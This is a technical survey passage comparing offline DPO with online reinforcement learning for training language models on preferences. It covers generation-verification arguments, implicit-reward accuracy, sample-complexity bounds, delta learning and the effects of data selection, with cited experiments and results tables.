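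They analysed a simplified model to find out what better responses contribute, and found that these help DPO most when the policy is still far from the target. In the model, a response is a number whose reward depends on how close it is to a target. One response in each pair is an ordinary sample from the policy and the other is the best of $K$ samples. Let $\delta$ be the distance from the policy's average response to the target, in standard deviations. When $\delta$ and $K$ are large, choosing the best sample multiplies the curvature of the loss by about $(\delta^2+1)/2$ compared with two ordinary samples. At three standard deviations that is a factor of five, so the same number of pairs determines the right answer much more precisely. Near the target the benefit disappears, because the curvature is at most three quarters of what two ordinary samples give.

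They also tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by an existing reward model. DPO on the new pairs beat DPO on the original ones 52.7 per cent of the time. After a second round, with responses from the improved policy, the figure was 58.6 per cent. The loss stayed the same, but the gain doesn't come from fresh responses alone, because the reward model also supplied new judgements and the second round added training.

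The mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between the effects of the loss and the data. They trained on pairs of the model's own responses using DPO, IPO, SLiC and a version of DPO that weakens the push against rejected responses. Models trained with these four losses scored between 29.3 and 30.1 per cent on MATH and between 79.7 and 81.2 on SuperCLUE-Math. When they kept DPO but changed the source of the responses, scores ranged from 28.2 to 29.9 on MATH and from 72.2 to 80.2 on SuperCLUE-Math. The source of the responses mattered slightly more than the loss on MATH and much more on SuperCLUE-Math.

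In the same study, PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures of how well a model wrote poems and slogans on request, so these variants of DPO may share a weakness that doesn't show when they are compared only with one another. But the loss cannot fully explain the gap between offline and online training. Swamy and colleagues used the same loss for both and still found a gap. Tang and colleagues found an online advantage on some tasks even when they used SFT on the better of two responses, which has no loss term that lowers the probability of the rejected response.

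## The view that judging is easier to learn than writing

A reader can often tell that a summary misses the point without being able to write a better one. If language models are similar, a set of comparisons could be large enough to train a good judge but too small to train a good writer. Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why online DPO beat offline DPO in their experiments, even though both used the same loss, settings and human labels. Offline DPO trains the writer directly on the comparisons, while online training uses them only to train a judge, then uses computation to find a policy that the judge scores highly.

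On this view, DPO has no fixed ceiling, but it needs more comparisons than online training to reach the same quality.

### Why a reward model should not help

The advantage of online training is odd because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and usually starts from the same network. Under the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. The policy's new responses add no information about people's preferences, since their scores come from the reward model. In principle, a developer with a reward model could calculate the optimal policy by working backwards from complete responses, without sampling.

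Swamy and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They prove that the offline method and reinforcement learning lead to the same policy, whatever pairs the dataset contains, if training always finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. In the simplest version, which has no reference policy, the offline method is DPO with plain log-probabilities as scores. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses.

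The proof has two steps. Both methods begin by fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to the same pairs over the same set of functions, so they must find the same best function. If the offline policy is $\hat\pi$, the reward model is therefore $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. Substituting this into the reinforcement-learning objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

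The largest possible value is zero, and only $\pi=\hat\pi$ achieves it. Reinforcement learning therefore recovers, after much more work, the same policy that the offline method had already found.

The same cancellation works for ordinary DPO, where the reward model is $\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and PPO's objective reduces to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. This version also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policies both with and without the reference term.

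A related theorem shows that an online method called SPIN makes the same average update as SFT if its loss is linear. SPIN treats the dataset's answers as chosen responses and the policy's own answers as rejected ones. With a linear loss, the gradient from the policy's own answers averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are. Sampling those answers therefore gives no advantage over SFT.

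The summarisation experiments come close to the theorem's assumptions, since the reward model is the policy's own starting network with one extra layer. Yet in a revised version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues report that a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 49.7 per cent of the time after offline DPO and 56.1 per cent after online DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures are 54.9 and 60.8 per cent. These leads of about six points are smaller than the 10 to 12 points in the original paper's data-size curve, which the revised version leaves out, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

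### Searching only among policies for simple judges

A maze illustrates the proposed answer. Checking a route is easier than drawing one, because the checker only has to confirm that the route crosses no walls and ends at the exit, while drawing it requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that many language tasks have one.

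Even if judging is easier than writing, that alone doesn't explain why online PPO keeps improving after SFT and DPO level off. If the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, both methods choose from equally many candidate functions, so a standard count of candidates gives neither an advantage. The explanation must also assume that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. A lot of evidence supports this tendency, though researchers disagree about its cause.

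If judging is easier to learn than writing, a reward model trained on limited data is likely to be a fairly simple judge. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that is optimal for that judge, so the two steps together can only produce policies that are optimal for some simple judge. Offline DPO searches over all policies, including many that fit the stored pairs just as well but are optimal only for complicated judges.

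A second theorem makes this precise. If the network can represent every policy that is optimal for some simple reward model, then training a simple reward model and optimising against it gives the same result as offline training restricted to those policies. The advantage comes from the built-in restriction to simple reward models, not from extra information in the data, so the result is consistent with the data-processing inequality. An offline method could gain the same advantage by imposing this restriction directly, but Swamy and colleagues see no clear way to do that without first training a reward model.

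### Why DPO's implicit reward is harder to learn

A simple reward can require a complicated policy, because a policy assigns a probability to each token before the response is complete, and the right probabilities depend on how the response will turn out. The preference for simple functions can therefore help DPO less than it helps a separate reward model, even though DPO's policy is also a reward model through its implicit reward.

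Reinforcement-learning researchers call the quantity it needs a Q-function, the value of taking an action now and acting well afterwards. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, define it step by step from the last token backwards. For the first $t$ tokens of a response, their definition amounts to

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\Big|\;y_{\le t}\Big],$$

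where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose a summary earns a reward of 1 if it mentions the writer's main problem and 0 otherwise. A judge of complete summaries only has to recognise whether the problem is there. Suppose also that the reference policy mentions the problem 60 per cent of the time after one opening word and 20 per cent of the time after another. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy has to triple the reference policy's odds of choosing the first word over the second. The reward itself doesn't depend on the opening word, and a different reference policy would need a different adjustment for the same reward. DPO has to learn all adjustments of this kind from labels on complete summaries.

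A policy and its Q-function are easy to convert into each other by taking logarithms or exponentials, but deriving either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Swamy and colleagues conclude that treating the policy as a reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning to write.

### Tests on summaries

If this view is right, a judge that scores whole responses should learn more from the same pairs than one that adds up token scores. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of judge from the same starting networks and compared the probability each gave to annotators' choices on held-out pairs, where guessing would score 0.5.

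| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward model that scores the whole response | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Sum of token log-probabilities, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The order is as predicted, but this measure penalises small margins as well as wrong rankings. A judge that ranked every pair correctly with a margin of 0.1 would score only 0.525. DPO was trained with a low learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.05, so its margins may be small for reasons unrelated to how well it judges.

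Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because only the ranking matters. Each judge picked the best of up to 25 summaries from either the SFT policy or the offline DPO policy, and GPT-4o compared the winners with human-written summaries. With enough summaries to choose from, the three judges finished in the same order as in the table. Whole-response reward models do seem to be better judges, but the result doesn't show that simplicity is the reason.

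Reward model size gives more direct evidence on simplicity. When selecting among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. Making the policy larger did improve the results. Both results fit the view that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them. But the dataset may also have been too small for the larger reward models to benefit from their size.

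The team also tested whether the new responses simply make the optimisation easier. Even redundant examples can do this, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku quicker to solve although the original squares already determine the answer. But nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger.

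The view's riskiest prediction is that online training should stop helping on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The team created such tasks in two ways. In one test, they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries of at most five tokens, which leave the policy little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the pairs. In the other, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written summary hidden from the model. A perfect judge would need the hidden summary, and a model that had it could copy it.

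The table shows how much a round of online DPO added to the 1.4-billion-parameter offline DPO policy in each case. The first three rows are win rates in per cent, and the last is the ROUGE-L score.

| Task | Offline DPO | After online DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary summaries, human labels | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary summaries from the SFT policy, GPT-4o labels | 56.8 | 65.2 |
| Two-word summaries | 21.9 | 23.2 |
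| ROUGE-L as the reward | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The gain fell from eight to ten points to about one for two-word summaries, and disappeared with ROUGE-L. A second pass of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score to 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

The ROUGE-L result gives this view only limited support, because any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model also predicts no gain there. A reward model has no access to the hidden summaries for new posts, so its scores will be inaccurate. The two-word result is more informative. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, so online training should still have helped if it mainly works by replacing unfamiliar responses with the policy's own. However, short responses also give a policy fewer ways to drift into text that the data don't cover, which could remove much of DPO's disadvantage even if judging isn't easier than writing.

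Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap between online and offline methods would close with unlimited comparisons, but this is hard to test because their hypothesis can fit either a constant or a shrinking gap. The gap stayed roughly constant as they added data, and they suggest that more data may teach the reward model increasingly complicated functions, each still simpler than the matching policy. They also expect larger gaps on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations over many turns. This prediction would be a better test because checking it doesn't require unlimited data.

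### How many comparisons each method needs

Statistical theory gives a more exact version of the claim that judging takes less data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, describe each response by a list of numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons and exact optimisation, the shortfall from the best policy is of order

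$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a learned reward},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ with DPO},$$

leaving out constants, the effects of coverage and the cost of the KL penalty. If the reward needs fewer features than the policy, the reward model has an advantage.

But the DPO bound falls faster as data are added. If the reward and the policy both have $d$ features, DPO's bound is smaller once the number of comparisons $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is 100 comparisons per feature when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the policy has ten times as many features as the reward, DPO needs 1,000 comparisons per policy feature for its bound to match. Nika and colleagues note that language models are usually trained on fewer comparisons than they have parameters, which would favour reward learning. That inference extrapolates from their DPO bound, which assumes a large enough sample.

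DPO's faster rate also has a drawback, because a fixed $\beta$ keeps the policy from reaching the highest true reward. To reach it, a developer has to lower $\beta$ as the dataset grows. The best $\beta$ and DPO's resulting shortfall are both of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Both methods then improve at the same rate, but DPO needs about $d_P/d_R$ times as many comparisons at every dataset size. This matches the pattern in the summarisation experiment, where a roughly constant lead would correspond to a constant multiple of the data.

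Shi and colleagues show that reward learning can need less data even when both models have the same number of parameters. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can take advantage of this by setting most of its weights to zero. DPO can't, because its score for the first token must also include the value of what the reference policy is likely to write next, and that can depend on all $d$ features. The squared error in the learned reward is of order

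$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

They cite a study in which a good reward model needed between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

The proof also doesn't cover reward models as they are ordinarily trained. Its bound on the reward model's error applies to a procedure that limits the number of non-zero weights, which is generally too slow to compute for large models. A faster procedure has an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. But the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and at that size the faster procedure's bound is worse than $d/n$. The theorem therefore shows an advantage over DPO only for the slow procedure. Ordinary reward-model training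 uses neither procedure and would have to find the sparse solution by itself, much as Swamy's team assume that networks find simple judges.

A small experiment by Shi and colleagues is consistent with the theory. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, using helpfulness and safety labels separately. The reward model learned the preferences from less data than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage appeared as the dataset shrank. This is what we would expect if the gap closes with more data, but the experiment measured only how well the models judged responses, and its largest dataset was small.

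### When DPO should win

Learning a reward model first doesn't help if the model can't represent what people want. Nika and colleagues consider a true reward that differs by up to $\varepsilon$ from the closest reward the model can express. Reward learning can then fall short by up to an extra $2\varepsilon$, however many comparisons are added. DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as data are added, provided the policy can come reasonably close to the ideal one. In this case, PPO levels off while DPO keeps improving.

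Shi and colleagues work out which method wins with unlimited data and exact optimisation, depending on what the two networks can represent.

| What the networks can represent | Better method |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Neither; both reach the best policy |
| The true reward but not the best policy | PPO, or a tie |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO, or a tie |
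| Neither, but both can express the same reward functions | Neither |
| Neither, and one can express more reward functions than the other | Either, depending on the task |

The second row qualifies the prediction that the gap closes with unlimited data. If the policy can't represent the best way of writing, PPO can stay ahead however many comparisons there are, as in AuxDPO's three-response example. Online DPO doesn't always close the gap, even though this analysis labels its new responses with the true preferences. With those labels, online DPO can outperform both PPO and offline DPO when neither network is adequate but both can express the same functions.

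The third row is most likely to apply when the reward model is much smaller than the policy or has had little training. But Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to represent the Q-function.

Their experiments match the table. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward beat DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO won when they instead trained only the last part of the reward model. These runs used online DPO, so they don't show that offline DPO would have won. They also attribute DPO's early success on film reviews to a weak reward model in the PPO baseline. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

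### The view that DPO pays too much attention to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that DPO's implicit reward is usually the worse judge, but they give a different reason. They argue that it relies too heavily on the particular tokens in the training responses, while a reward model depends more on what the responses mean.

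Suppose a prompt asks for agreement in one word. The policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.15 and "Nope" 0.05, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If training changes only the output layer, a DPO step raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", say by 0.1 each. Probabilities must still sum to one, and "Yes" gains more than "No" loses, so "Sure" and "Nope" both become about 0.04 nats less likely. The implicit reward of "Sure" has fallen even though it means the same as the preferred answer, and the model has learned nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope".

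A reward model doesn't make its responses compete for probability. It computes a score from a vector $h$, the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response. If only the final layer is trained, one step changes the score of a new response $y$ in proportion to

$$h(y)\cdot\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big].$$

The score for "Sure" rises if the network represents it as more like "Yes" than "No". Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-word responses and fixed hidden representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at 50 per cent however long training continues. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

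The same thing happened in a controlled experiment with full training and longer responses. The experiment trained models to rank four ways of agreeing with a statement above four ways of disagreeing. Reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit rewards scored about 2 per cent, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

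Real preference data gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general chat responses, and RewardMATH contains solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
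| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out solutions | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Solutions from another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did badly when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed, especially on the second mathematics dataset. It also did worse than the explicit reward model on ordinary held-out chat responses, and Razin and colleagues think this is because those responses differ from the training responses mainly in wording. But after training on chat, it was ten points better than the explicit model on mathematics and code. Dependence on tokens doesn't explain that lead, and the team acknowledge that other factors must be involved.

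Experiments also ruled out two simpler explanations for reward models' advantage over implicit rewards. One is that an implicit reward depends on the network's representations of unfinished responses, which might be misleading, but reward models kept their advantage when they were given those representations too. The other is that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, but dropping the reference policy didn't remove the advantage either.

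### Can a model judge what it cannot write?

The strongest challenge to the generation-verification account is a proof that a policy's implicit reward can judge responses correctly even if the policy has not learned to write correct ones. For a margin $\delta$, Razin and colleagues construct a policy whose implicit reward scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, but which raises the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy still needs at least 45 million attempts on average to produce one.

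A test of this view used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from pairs in which only the chosen response was a valid cycle. On held-out pairs, its implicit reward was 99.3 per cent accurate, slightly better than the reward model's 98.0. The policy itself never produced a valid cycle, even for the networks in its training data.

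This is a serious problem for the claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because they have to learn a Q-function. The task has an extreme generation-verification gap, yet the implicit reward was accurate. One reason may be that the Q-function can be simple. When correct answers are this rare, nearly every unfinished route is almost certain to fail, so its Q-value stays close to zero until the last few tokens. The policy can leave most of its probabilities unchanged and adjust only those near the end. In a summary, by contrast, the opening words can noticeably change the chance of a good result.

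The experiment is weaker evidence against the broader claim that writing takes more data than judging. The DPO policy learned to judge but not to write, as that claim would suggest. The experiment had no reinforcement-learning run for comparison. Such a run would probably have failed too, because a policy that never produces a valid cycle has no success to reinforce. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may contribute to the difference between policies trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning, but they dispute that these gaps explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

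The two accounts differ most clearly on very short responses. For a one-token response, Swamy's team expect no gap between online and offline training, because the reward and the policy are equally simple. Razin's team prove their starkest result for this same case. The two-word summaries, where online training added only about one point, therefore favour Swamy's account. They don't refute Razin's, because the proof concerns words that never appear in training, and a large set of short summaries probably includes most common words.

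The two explanations also have different implications for adding data. If DPO depends too much on wording, new pairs should help most when they express familiar judgements in new ways. A developer could test this by paraphrasing the stored responses and keeping the original labels, which should narrow the gap between DPO and online training. If the difficulty is instead learning how to plan a response, paraphrases would add little, and DPO would need many more judgements about different responses.

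## The view that data choice and tuning explain the gap

Settings and data can change a method's results more than the choice between offline and online training. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tuning alone took PPO from far below the SFT model to above it on programming problems. DPO can do well or collapse on Reddit summaries, depending on $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data. Comparing a well-tuned version of one method with a badly tuned version of the other could therefore produce almost any gap. Sceptics suspect that many published gaps arose this way, or because the offline method had poor preference pairs to learn from. They think DPO often levels off only because the added pairs were bad.

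### Rankings that change with model size

Most papers test a new method with their own code, models and data, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran eight algorithms in one code base, with the same optimiser and learning rate, on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. SFT trained the models on the dataset's solutions, DPO and SimPO used pairs of the model's own answers, and the online method was a version of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format.

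| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online training beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. It took 84 minutes on two GPUs, while SFT took 14 minutes on one, so it used twelve times as much GPU time. At 0.5 billion parameters, it took about 46 times as long as DPO and scored slightly lower. Li didn't run it on the two larger models, so this study doesn't show whether it would have kept its lead at those sizes.

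The offline ranking reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from last to first and SFT came last. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. But LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal. The scoring method explains part of the reversal. When Li extracted answers more leniently, SimPO's score at 7 billion fell to 81.0, behind DPO at 85.0 and ahead of SFT at 80.3. Even with this scoring, DPO overtakes SFT as the models get larger. This is a good reason to be cautious about the summarisation experiments, because many of them used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

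The choice of online algorithm mattered even more. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6 and 5.2 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters, and the second scored so low because its training broke down. A researcher who tried only those two would have concluded that offline training was better.

Every method used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, so some of these differences may reflect tuning. The task also limits what the results can show about preference data. GSM8K answers are right or wrong, so the online method could learn from exact feedback on whether every new answer was correct, whereas PPO trained on human comparisons gets only a reward model's estimate. The online method's lead also didn't carry over to the harder problems in MATH, where it and four other methods scored between 26.5 and 27.0 per cent.

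Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse. But the test could detect only large improvements, because plain DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds and Li used a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. An equally noisy variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, led by 4.1. All the variants ran at their published default settings, so tuning might also change the order. The result does support the sceptics' point that a gain of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence that a new loss is better.

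### Learning from two weak answers

A preference pair can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that DPO learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, the "delta", and doesn't need either to be good. They first tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where the response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading.

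Geng and colleagues then tried the method on a full post-training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used preference data built from 271,000 prompts, responses from large models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. They kept the prompts but used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one for every rejected response, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original data.

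Across 21 combinations of larger and smaller Qwen models, the gains grew as the difference in quality between the paired responses rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were as good as the trained model's own. These plateaus come from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs, and a developer would gain little by paying for stronger chosen responses. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model's responses with those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made the trained model worse. Both responses lost probability in those runs, as in the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe, although both were probably better than the model's usual writing.

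Geng and colleagues explain why weak pairs can help with a simple classifier, which also shows how they can stop helping. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. A student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$. On average, training moves it along a straight line,

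$$\theta_t=\theta_0+k\,t\,(\theta_c-\theta_r),$$

where both teachers' vectors have length one, $t$ counts updates and $k$ depends on the learning rate. The difference $\theta_c-\theta_r$ always points partly towards the truth, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference is error, which in many dimensions is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors and does little harm at first.

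Suppose the student is right 74.7 per cent of the time and the teachers 70.5 and 59.7 per cent. If all their errors are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy rises to about 75.2 per cent and then declines towards 57.5, even though every update uses new data. The loss in this example never flattens out as DPO's does, so the example exaggerates the decline. But it shows that two fixed teachers can help the student for a while and then harm it, however many new preference pairs they supply.

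### Quality and style look alike to the loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

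The target depends on how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, which is why two weak sources can be enough. More pairs from the same two sources improve the estimate of this ratio but don't change the target.

The formula applies to style as much as to quality. Suppose 60 per cent of chosen responses and 40 per cent of rejected ones use bold text, and they otherwise don't differ. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best-fitting policy's odds of using bold text are $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300, times the reference policy's. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

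A test from October 2026 suggests that this is a practical problem for delta learning. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a preference dataset with responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. They prove that a feature such as bold text then identifies the chosen response with accuracy

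$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models use it. In the example above, that is 60 per cent. The accuracy doesn't fall as the dataset grows, so collecting more pairs from the same two models never removes the shortcut.

The original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets on average lowered it slightly. The results were similar for other small models, although DPO learned to predict the labels more accurately on the single-pair data. In the dataset that paired Qwen3 4B with the 0.6B model, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 55 per cent in the original dataset. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose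 from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success. Missing judgements are unlikely to be the reason, since relabelling their best pairs with GPT-4o made almost no difference to the average. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences to see whether performance recovered, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, it doesn't favour PPO, because fitting a reward model to the same pairs would also push it towards rewarding bold text and length, and PPO would then optimise for them.

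### Choosing better pairs

A better chosen response usually improves DPO's results more than a worse rejected one. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then ran DPO on Tülu 3's SFT model. They measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, using the best response as the chosen one instead of the fourth-best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected.

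Pan's result seems to conflict with the finding by Geng and colleagues that chosen responses soon stop mattering, since both teams started from the same model. The two results differ mostly on chat. In Pan's experiment, scores on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 per cent whichever responses made up the pair.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as many reported differences between methods. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public preference datasets with identical settings. Depending on the dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged between 50.2 and 54.0 over 14 benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points, though on a different set of benchmarks. Many of the preference labels also look doubtful. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model's rankings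 matched only 70 to 80 per cent of them.

The team then built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, by keeping well-written prompts, dropping duplicates and mostly removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores. The first version had 170,000 pairs and gave the Llama model an average of 54.2. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised this to 55.4, and another 3,000 pairs, mainly requests for information and reasoning tasks, raised it to 56.0. The final dataset was 30 per cent smaller than the best of the original five, yet gave higher averages for all eight models tested.

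DPO gained nearly two points from 12 per cent more data, at a size where the Olmo 3 developers had seen scores fall. The comparison slightly favours UltraMix, because the team chose the additions after seeing where the first version did badly on the same benchmarks used for the final results. The reward model used for filtering also added preference information that the original pairs lacked. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating any one DPO curve as the limit of the method.

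### Research agents without online training

Online training is especially expensive for agents that search the web, because every practice attempt involves real searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model online with GRPO. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They then trained another agent, OffSeeker, with SFT on 33,000 worked examples and DPO on 21,000 preference pairs.

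DPO improved on SFT by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all six benchmarks. On BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of hard research questions in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6 per cent, slightly more than WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker but was trained online, beat it on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three.

These agents differ in their data and starting models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of online training. Comparisons within each model family give widely different results. Online training raised WebSailor-v2's score on BrowseComp-ZH from 28.3 to 44.1, far more than DPO added to OffSeeker, while DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker shows that a small team can build a competitive agent offline, but online training might still have improved it.

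The saving is also smaller than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues count OffSeeker's search costs as zero and leave out the searches needed to collect the data. Their questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls each. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, the SFT examples alone could have cost up to $370, about as much as the GRPO experiment. However, other developers can reuse the examples for free, whereas every new online run adds its own search costs.

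### What developers do

Developers of large models rarely treat DPO and online training as alternatives. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the usual sequence has changed. Meta trained Llama 3, released in July 2024, without online reinforcement learning. It ran six rounds, each time training a reward model, sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping the best for SFT and then running DPO. The best models from each round were the starting point for the next. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were instead trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

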